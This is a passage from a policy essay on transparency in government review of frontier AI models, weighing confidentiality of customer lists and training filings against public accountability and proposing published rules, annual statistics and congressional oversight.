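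The messages are a harder case. The government argues that the list of partners comes from confidential customer lists that companies supplied for national security purposes. Companies have a legitimate interest in hiding their customers from rivals, and hackers could use a published list to choose whom to attack for early access to a powerful model. But CSET thinks the public needs to know who has access to the most advanced capabilities, especially hacking and military strategy, because these capabilities could help individuals concentrate power. The rule meant to protect business also prevents people from finding out whether the government gives its friends early access.

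Secrecy also makes favourable decisions less convincing. If officials clear a model under unpublished rules, customers can't tell how demanding the test was, and a company that was treated fairly can't show it. CSET warns that excessive government secrecy could also cause mistrust and misunderstanding between countries. A foreign government that knows only that American companies file secret training plans may assume the worst.

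These problems would be worse in a review before training. Outsiders can test a released model and may notice what officials missed, but before training they have nothing to test. If the company later cancels the run or keeps the model for its own staff, outsiders may never learn that the run was planned.

A government could avoid much of this downside without exposing any company's secrets. It could publish the rules, the questions companies have to answer and the legal basis for asking them. Once a year it could report how many filings it received, how long it took to read them, how often companies changed their plans as a result and how accurate their forecasts were. Delaying publication by a year would make these figures less useful to rivals, which matters because there are so few companies. The UK government proposes that an independent panel of experts from several fields oversee decisions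 about what to share, and warns against criteria so strict that too much is kept secret.

Someone outside the executive branch should also be able to read the complete filings and what officials wrote about them. In the United States, this could be a congressional committee whose staff have security clearances. Congress has a stronger claim to the seven-page framework than Protect Democracy does, because FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress. A president can still resist by claiming executive privilege.
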